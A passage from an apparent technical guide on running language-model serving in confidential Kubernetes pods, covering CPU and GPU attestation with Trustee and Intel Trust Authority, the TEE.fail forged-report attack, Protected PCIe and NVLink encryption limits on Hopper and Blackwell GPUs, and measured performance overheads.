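2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and requests a TDX report that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
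3. The client checks the report's signature, the nonce, the hash and the guest's measurements.
4. The client opens an HTTPS connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The server generates a new nonce for the GPU, checks that the GPU is ready and not in development mode, and has NRAS verify its evidence.
6. The client checks the resulting token against its own policy and uploads the workload through the same connection.

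Like the temporary public key in Trustee's protocol, the certificate ensures that the client sends the workload to the guest that produced the CPU report. To link the GPU, Trustee's protocol has the CPU sign a hash of the GPU evidence, whereas CENSUS's test only sent the GPU's token over a connection that the client already trusted. In the test, the server also chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server's measured code to deliver a new result.

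Both attestations worked, but the engineers couldn't verify everything behind the measurements. They reproduced the measurement of Google's virtual firmware with a tool from Google, but Google hadn't published the firmware's source code. In their test, the value of one of the registers that TDX uses to record the boot process varied too much to predict. They also had to use the driver version in NVIDIA's guide, because a newer one crashed the guest's kernel. A Kata pod avoids this problem because its driver and kernel come from one tested image.

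### When the CPU evidence is forged

All of these links between the CPU and the GPU assume that the CPU's report is genuine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access can break this assumption. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between the processor and its memory and recovered a key that Intel's attestation relies on. The server was fully up to date, and Intel's service rated it as trusted. With the key, they could sign any TDX report without running a protected guest.

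The researchers then combined a forged CPU report with the NVIDIA attestation of a GPU in a different computer and presented the GPU's result as their own. This let two applications pass attestation while running with no protection. Both were built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. One was an interactive programming tool and the other a front end for a language model.

The researchers didn't test Trustee, but the same attack would probably get past its checks. The forged report could contain the expected measurement, the right nonce, the attacker's public key and the hash of a genuine GPU report. Trustee would find every value correct and encrypt the model key with that public key, so the attacker could decrypt it. NRAS couldn't prevent this because the GPU's evidence would be valid.

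On AMD processors, the researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside an SEV-SNP guest. This breaks the guest's confidentiality, but they describe forged attestation only for Intel's technologies.

On 28 October 2025, Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason that day in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and added that it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of current processors, so the weakness is likely to last as long as this hardware remains in use.

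CENSUS points out that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel, like the attackers, could in principle sign false evidence. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but an owner who uses TDX still has to trust Intel's conduct as well as its hardware.

Owners can reduce the risk by checking where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the guest's attestation to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. The owner could then confirm that the guest runs on a machine in a known data centre, where an attacker is less likely to reach the memory. The scheme is designed to stop attackers from relaying evidence or combining it from several machines.

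A stricter option is for the owner to accept only processors that a trusted data centre has listed, so that a key stolen from any other processor is useless. SEV-SNP reports include a chip identifier, and Intel's attestation results can include a platform identifier. In Red Hat's example, this check would fall under the instance identity category, for which the policy made no claim. Neither option helps a model owner whose customer keeps the servers on its own premises, since the customer would control the approved location and could also be the attacker.

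### Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service, also offers composite attestation. The guest sends it evidence from TDX and the GPU in one request and receives one signed token that covers both.

| | Trustee | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The owner, or someone the owner trusts | Intel |
| CPU evidence with a GPU | TDX or SEV-SNP | TDX |
| Result | A token and, if the policy allows, the secret | A token |
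| Link between the two reports | The CPU's report contains a hash of the GPU evidence | The CPU's and GPU's evidence are collected independently |

An owner who uses Trust Authority still needs a key broker that accepts its tokens, but Intel maintains the verifier, so the owner does not have to run an Attestation Service. The signed data in Intel's sample token includes a nonce and the guest's public key but no hash of the GPU evidence. The connection between the CPU and GPU therefore seems to depend more on the measured guest software than it does with Trustee.

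The recipient of a token still has to decide whether to accept the guest, because a token can report problems. In Intel's sample token, the GPUs pass every check, but the CPU's status is `OutOfDate`, with six security advisories listed. Intel's sample GPU policies can require a certain model and driver version, but none checks the CPU's status. Intel describes most of them as fragments for a larger policy, and an owner who used one unchanged would accept the outdated CPU.

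CENSUS advises recipients to also compare the values in the token with the original TDX report, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware's signature. Its engineers also advise this because they found a bug in the service during their tests and reported it to Intel.

Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds, so a stolen token expires soon. The guest has to complete its requests in that time or attest again. A slow response from NRAS can also make the nonce expire before the exchange finishes, so Intel recommends that programs be ready to retry. For production use, Intel advises customers to supply their own NRAS key, since NVIDIA may otherwise limit the number of requests.

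### Attesting again after the start

Trustee checks a guest when the guest requests a secret, and a pod that has received all its secrets may never contact Trustee again. A model server can therefore run for weeks after being checked only in its first minute. An expired cookie or token doesn't stop the server, because expiry only prevents further requests.

A later attestation would show that NVIDIA had revoked a firmware manifest, that Intel or AMD now considered the CPU's firmware outdated, or that the owner had tightened the policy. It wouldn't show that an attacker had taken over the model server through a malicious prompt or a software bug, because the launch measurement describes only how the guest started.

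The GPU network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats attestation throughout a machine's life. Other network members, called validators, collect new reports and forward them to a key broker. Each virtual machine must also keep the IP address from its first attestation. This makes it harder to copy an encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, although an attacker who controls the local network might be able to keep the address.

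Owners of Kata pods can get a similar effect with secrets that expire. For example, the owner could give the model server a network certificate, valid for one day, that only Trustee can renew. The pod would then have to attest every day, and clients would stop connecting to a pod that failed. Trustee can't take back the model key, which stays in the guest's memory until the pod ends, but new user data would no longer reach the pod.

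This arrangement makes running pods depend on Trustee and NRAS. CENSUS describes the same trade-off for encrypted disks. With an external key broker, the owner can refuse the key the next time a machine starts, but the machine can't start if the broker is unreachable. A key that the guest creates and seals to its own virtual security chip works without a network, but nobody can revoke it from outside. Pods that use expiring certificates should renew them well before they expire, so that a short NRAS outage doesn't disconnect every model server at once.

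## Pods with several GPUs, and the limits of NVLink

A confidential pod needs several GPUs to run a model that doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. While computing, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, so the encrypted PCIe channel between the guest and each GPU doesn't protect this data.

### Why large models need NVLink

A language model's weights often take two bytes per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the serving software has to split the model across several GPUs. A common method is tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every layer.

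A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. With two GPUs, the software divides both into halves:

xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

The first GPU computes x₁W₁ and the second computes x₂W₂. An operation called an all-reduce then adds the two parts and gives every GPU the full result. The GPUs have to do this in every layer, for every step of the computation, so a slow connection leaves them waiting for each other.

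In a confidential pod, the GPUs can't exchange this data directly over PCIe, because NVIDIA's stack doesn't support peer-to-peer DMA. Sending it through the guest's memory would require encryption and a staging buffer in both directions. NVLink avoids this and, on an H100, carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction, about seven times as much as the GPU's PCIe connection.

In an eight-GPU Hopper server, every GPU connects to four NVSwitches, which forward data between any two GPUs at full speed. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, a background service, programs the routes through the switches, so whoever runs it decides which GPUs can reach each other.

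### Which GPUs a pod can have

Version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's reference architecture supports either one GPU per pod or all the GPUs in the server. The draft for version 1.1.0 adds the B300.

| GPU | One GPU per pod | All GPUs in one pod | CC mode for all GPUs | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Yes | `ppcie` | Unencrypted |
| B200 | Yes | Yes | `on` | Encrypted |
| B300 (draft) | Yes | Yes | `on` | Encrypted |
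| RTX Pro 6000 | Yes | No | – | No NVLink |

Single-GPU passthrough gives each virtual machine only one GPU, so one server must be able to run several single-GPU pods, even though NVIDIA's list of supported platforms, taken literally, rules this out.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Protected PCIe verifier states that each GPU can go to a different confidential virtual machine if all GPUs are in CC mode, but that they must all go to the same one if all are in Protected PCIe mode. The release notes for version 1.0.0 also limit the same-machine requirement to pods with several GPUs. An eight-GPU server can therefore run eight single-GPU pods, which may all belong to different owners.

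On a B200 server, small and large pods both use the `on` mode, so an operator can run eight small pods during the day and one large pod at night without changing the GPUs' mode. On a Hopper server, the operator has to remove every user's pod and then switch the GPUs between `on` and `ppcie`.

### Protected PCIe

In CC mode, an H100 blocks other GPUs from reaching its protected memory over NVLink. Two confidential H100s would therefore have to pass all shared data through copy engines, which encrypt it on one GPU and decrypt it on the other. According to NVIDIA, this adds delay and restricts how programs can move data.

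Protected PCIe avoids this overhead by letting the GPUs exchange plaintext over NVLink. All eight GPUs and four NVSwitches go to one pod VM. Data between the guest and each GPU still crosses PCIe encrypted. NVIDIA made the mode generally available with CUDA 12.8 and said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

The owner therefore has to trust that nobody with physical access taps the NVLink connections. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this data but gives three reasons why it would be difficult:

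- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get an analyser that can decode its signals.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to connect the analyser.
- The connection might disturb the signals enough to slow the GPUs or corrupt data, which the user could notice.

All three are practical obstacles, not cryptographic guarantees. TEE.fail overcame similar obstacles on the memory bus, although that bus follows a public standard and has removable modules. The risk may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but less so on a customer's own premises.

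### Why the pod needs the switches

Since the switches handle plaintext, the owner has to trust them as much as the GPUs. A host that controlled a switch might be able to send traffic to a GPU in another VM. Protected PCIe prevents this by assigning all four switches to the same pod VM as the GPUs. Fabric Manager then runs inside the guest, where the CPU's launch measurement covers it.

According to NVIDIA, attestation in Protected PCIe mode measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. The verifier therefore has to check evidence from twelve devices instead of one. NVIDIA provides a separate verifier for this mode and recommends version 2 because version 1 is deprecated.

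The owner's release policy has to cover every GPU and switch assigned to the pod. A policy that checks only the first GPU would release the model key even if the fifth GPU had failed attestation. For a Protected PCIe pod, the policy should require a passing result for all eight GPUs and all four switches. The owner should also confirm that their version of Trustee collects and checks the switches' evidence, because a GPU's report doesn't replace it.

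### Requesting eight GPUs

The user requests the GPUs and switches in the pod's definition. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* gives this example:

```yaml
resources:
  limits:
    nvidia.com/pgpu: "8"
    nvidia.com/nvswitch: "4"
    memory: 128Gi
```

The runtime class is the same as for a single GPU. The pod stays Pending until a node has all eight GPUs and all four switches free, so even one small pod on the server can keep it waiting. Kata Containers gives the same numbers without distinguishing between Hopper and Blackwell. The number of NVSwitches varies by server design, so the user should check how many the node advertises.

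Kubernetes only counts these resources and doesn't enforce NVIDIA's rule. A pod that requests two GPUs may start on a suitable node, even though NVIDIA doesn't support this. An administrator can prevent it with an admission policy, a cluster rule that can reject a pod definition before scheduling. The policy would allow GPU requests only for one GPU or eight.

NVIDIA tests the pod by running `nvidia-smi -L`, which should list eight GPUs. The example uses the same vector-addition image as a single-GPU pod, and that program runs on one GPU, so its success doesn't prove that NVLink works. NVIDIA's sample program for measuring traffic between GPUs, `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest`, can't be used to check NVLink either, because NVIDIA expects it to fail under Protected PCIe.

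A better test uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduce and similar operations. It is the only GPU communication library that NVIDIA supports in this mode. NCCL 2.26.2 slows some programs by up to 10% under Protected PCIe, but version 2.26.3 fixes this.

System memory can also limit large pods. Older versions of QEMU require the host to have twice as much memory as it can give to virtual machines, according to NVIDIA's operations guide. Ubuntu 25.10, the reference architecture's host system, includes a fix.

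### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs encrypt data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. An NVSwitch forwards only ciphertext, so the owner no longer has to trust it. Kata Containers describes the switches as outside the trusted computing base, the components whose failure could expose the data. This is why Blackwell doesn't need a `ppcie` mode.

Encryption also protects against someone who taps the connection inside the server. It doesn't protect availability, since whoever controls a switch can still drop or delay traffic. They can probably also see which GPUs exchange data and how much, because the switch has to route each packet.

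In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's driver release that month still limited these machines to one GPU. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* tried eight and found that NVLink didn't appear in the guest. The user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. The reference architecture for Kata added support in May 2026.

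A reply in that thread says the encryption hardware works at nearly the full speed of the connection, so performance doesn't suffer. Measurements on B200s show that raw NVLink bandwidth drops noticeably, but the effect on most language-model serving is much smaller.

### What a pod can't have

Several common ways of sharing or connecting GPUs don't work in a confidential pod. The draft notes for version 1.1.0 list new hardware and software versions but don't lift any of these restrictions.

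| Feature | H100 and H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or four GPUs in one pod | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Confidential and ordinary GPU pods on one node | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| MIG or vGPU | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| CUDA IPC | Only with one GPU per pod | Worked in a test with several GPUs |
| NVSwitch multicast | Unsupported | Unsupported |

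On Hopper, the restriction on pods with two or four GPUs exists because NVLink traffic is unencrypted. If two pods shared the switches, one of them, or the host, would have to control routes that carry the other pod's plaintext. Putting two Hopper GPUs in one pod in the ordinary `on` mode wouldn't help, because CUDA's functions for direct access between GPUs return an error in that mode.

On Blackwell, the rule seems to come from the supported software rather than the encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a confidential virtual machine can have "up to eight" GPUs, which suggests that smaller groups are possible. But NVIDIA's reference architecture requires all the GPUs to go to one pod VM. An operator might find that four B200s work in one pod, but NVIDIA doesn't support that arrangement.

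Ordinary virtual machines can already use smaller groups of GPUs. The Kubernetes guide to GPU passthrough for KubeVirt describes how Fabric Manager can divide a server's NVLink network into partitions. Each virtual machine requests one complete partition. Fabric Manager keeps the partitions apart by controlling the switches, so this arrangement alone wouldn't protect a confidential Hopper pod from the host.

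The GPU Operator prepares whole nodes, so an administrator can't reserve four of a node's eight GPUs for confidential pods and use the other four for ordinary containers. A cluster with only one GPU server can therefore run confidential or ordinary GPU work, but not both at once.

NVIDIA does not support splitting a GPU with MIG or vGPU in CC mode. A user in the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* points out that NVIDIA's first white paper on CC showed several tenants on one GPU, while the newer one omits this. An owner of several small models can still run them in one container on a single GPU, but the models then share one TEE and are less protected from each other.

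In August 2025, NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA, which transfers data directly between a network card and GPU memory, as incompatible with confidential computing. NVIDIA's later operations guide still lists it as unsupported. The restriction mainly affects models that run across several servers.

CUDA's interprocess communication (IPC) lets one process use GPU memory that another process has allocated. Many model servers run a separate process for each GPU and use IPC to exchange data quickly. Under Protected PCIe, the IPC functions return an error, so the server has to use NCCL instead. Pods with a single GPU can use IPC normally.

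Protected PCIe also restricts other ways of moving data between GPUs. According to NVIDIA, a program can copy directly from one GPU to another with `cudaMemcpyAsync` if it first enables access between them. The function `cudaMemcpyPeer`, which is made for such copies, returns an error. Copies that would pass through system memory also fail. A program written for an ordinary eight-GPU server may therefore need small changes.

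NVSwitch multicast lets a GPU send data once and have the switches deliver copies to several others. NVIDIA listed the multicast functions as unsupported for Protected PCIe in August 2025, and a test in June 2026 found them still blocked on the B200. Encryption could explain the restriction on Blackwell, because each recipient has to be able to decrypt the same message, but it can't explain the restriction on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

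### The cost of needing three GPUs

The model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB for its weights. Three H100s have 240 GB in total, which leaves 40 GB for the KV cache. On an ordinary server, the model's owner could pay for three GPUs and leave the other five for someone else. With Protected PCIe, the pod takes all eight, so the owner pays about 2.7 times as much to run the same model.

The owner has several ways to reduce this waste.

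| Arrangement | GPUs reserved | GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|
| One copy on three H100s | 8 | 3 |
| Two copies on three H100s each | 8 | 6 |
| Two copies on four H100s each | 8 | 8 |
| One copy with 8-bit weights on an H200 | 1 | 1 |

More copies of a model help only if enough users need it. Groups of four GPUs are often easier to use than groups of three, because many serving programs require the model's internal dimensions to be divisible by the number of GPUs.

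Storing each weight in one byte instead of two reduces the model to 100 GB. It then fits on one H200, which has 141 GB of memory, so the owner can use a single-GPU pod. This avoids the unused GPUs and the unencrypted NVLink traffic, but the owner has to check that the less precise weights don't make the model's answers worse. A B200 can also hold the smaller version, but not the original 200 GB.

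An eight-GPU pod is also harder to replace. Kubernetes can't start the new pod on the same server until the old one releases its GPUs, so a driver update or a restart to get new encryption keys interrupts the service unless the operator has a second server free. With eight single-GPU pods, the operator could replace one at a time.

### Measurements on eight B200s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of these overheads. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, which has an interest in low figures. They tested ordinary TDX virtual machines, without Kata, on one Intel server with eight B200s. The GPUs and their driver should behave similarly in a Kata pod, but they didn't measure attestation or start-up time, or test any AMD processor.

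The researchers ran each workload twice on the same hardware, once with TDX and CC mode and once without either. They restarted the system before each run because a GPU could otherwise remain in a bad state. In one early test without a restart, a workload seemed to lose 16% of its speed, but the true loss was 2%.

| Workload | GPUs used | Loss with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
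| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Serving Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. The four- and eight-GPU figures are medians of five runs per setting, with 32 simultaneous requests of 1,024 input and 2,048 output tokens. Single runs of the same eight-GPU test gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, so small differences elsewhere in the study may be due to chance.

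The loss depends strongly on how much text the model writes. With 1,024 input tokens and only 256 output tokens, eight GPUs lost 14.4% of their throughput. Encryption slows prompt processing most, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data in that phase. While the model writes, they exchange much less data per step and spend more of the time reading GPU memory. An owner whose model classifies documents with one-word answers should expect a larger loss than the headline figures.

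Using fewer GPUs per copy of a model can also help. On four GPUs, the model reached 94% of its speed on eight. Two copies on four GPUs each, with 32 requests per copy, would together produce about 4,840 tokens per second if they didn't slow each other down. One confidential copy on all eight GPUs produced about 3,940 with 64 requests. An owner who has to take all eight GPUs under the all-or-one rule can still divide them this way inside the pod. The study doesn't show a virtual machine with only four GPUs.

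For long prompts, Asad and Grunseid recommend dividing a mixture-of-experts model by its experts (groups of weights that process different tokens) rather than using tensor parallelism. In their tests, the loss with tensor parallelism rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without it, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. But the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the method of division may not explain the whole difference. They found no measurable loss in another test with tensor parallelism, which used eight GPUs, 32,000-token prompts and longer answers.

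### What NVLink encryption costs

To measure NVLink directly, the researchers moved data between four B200s.

| Measurement | CC off | CC on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by the computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by the computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
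| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times |

The first four rows are probably totals for all pairs of GPUs, because they far exceed what one GPU can send. In an all-to-all operation, each GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Mixture-of-experts models use this operation to distribute tokens. The paper gives the loss for both NCCL operations as 10%, but the speeds it reports imply losses of 16% and 13%.

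These losses are small compared with the slowdown from encrypting data for Hopper's copy engines or sending it through the guest's memory. They affect a program only while it waits for data from another GPU, so serving can lose 3% when the connection loses 16%. Training exchanges more data in each step, and the researchers attribute its whole slowdown to encrypted NVLink traffic. The loss grows with 8-bit numbers because computation takes less time, making communication a larger share of each step.

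### What the connection to the CPU costs

Asad and Grunseid report that large transfers between the guest and one B200 reached about 10 GB/s with encryption. One CPU core did nearly all the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads didn't make it faster, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a speed of 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection, and don't explain why the first figure is lower than 10 GB/s.

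At 10 GB/s, loading 100 GB of weights onto one GPU takes 10 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds on an unprotected machine. At 3.5 GB/s, it takes about 29 seconds. Several GPUs can load their parts of a model at the same time, since each has its own encrypted session. The slowdown matters more for servers that repeatedly move weights or conversation data out of GPU memory to make room.

Small commands can add more delay over time than bulk data transfers, because generating each token may require hundreds of them. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 µs without confidential computing and 15.7 µs with it. With eight GPUs in the virtual machine, each command took about 31 µs.

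CUDA graphs avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of commands and starting it as a whole. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential computing made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The researchers estimate the extra time at 12 µs per command, which predicts about 2.2 ms for this test. The measured difference was 3.7 ms, so the formula gives only a rough lower estimate.

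Unmodified serving software can be much slower for another reason. SGLang, an open-source model server, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In CC mode, the program has to wait for that copy, which leaves the GPU idle. This idle time caused the 34–39% loss on one GPU.

The researchers moved the copy to a separate thread and made several other changes. With these changes and a different model, the loss fell below 1% in one series of tests. In a second series, with ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the highest was 6.5%. Operators should check whether their version of the serving software includes such changes before expecting a loss of a few percent.

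### Models that span several servers

A Kubernetes pod runs on one node, and a Kata pod VM can't span two servers. A model too large for eight GPUs therefore needs several pods, each with its own memory encryption, GPUs and attestation. The pods also have to verify each other's identity, which they can do here too with network keys from Trustee.

Asad and Grunseid describe how data between such pods passes from the first GPU to its CPU, over the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. GPUDirect RDMA would bypass both CPUs, but CC mode blocks it. One GPU's encrypted connection runs at about 10 GB/s, so it could use only a fifth of a 400-gigabit network card, which carries up to 50 GB/s. The pods also have to encrypt the data they send over the network, since the host controls the network.

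This is a problem for a common setup in large services, where one group of GPUs processes prompts and has to send its working data for every conversation to another group, which generates the answers. Asad and Grunseid expect this transfer to be harder with confidential computing but didn't measure the effect. If the GPU and the network card both supported trusted I/O, they could exchange data directly inside the protected boundary.

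Rack-scale systems avoid the ordinary network by extending NVLink across many servers. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, for example, connect 72 GPUs in one rack. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack-scale platform with confidential computing that covers CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. Neither version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture for Kata nor NVIDIA's draft for version 1.1.0 lists any rack-scale platform.

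To support Vera Rubin, Kata, the guest image and Trustee would all need to handle a different CPU TEE, and the list of GPUs would need a new entry. The Vera processor uses the Arm architecture, so it has neither SEV-SNP nor TDX, the only CPU technologies that the current confidential runtime classes support.

Operators can already divide a rack's NVLink network among tenants. In the release notes for its 580 data-centre driver, NVIDIA describes a default mode that requires resetting a GPU whenever it moves to another partition. The reset helps keep one tenant's data from the next. But the operator still controls the partitions, so a confidential workload that spans a rack would also need encrypted NVLink traffic and attestation evidence from every GPU it uses.
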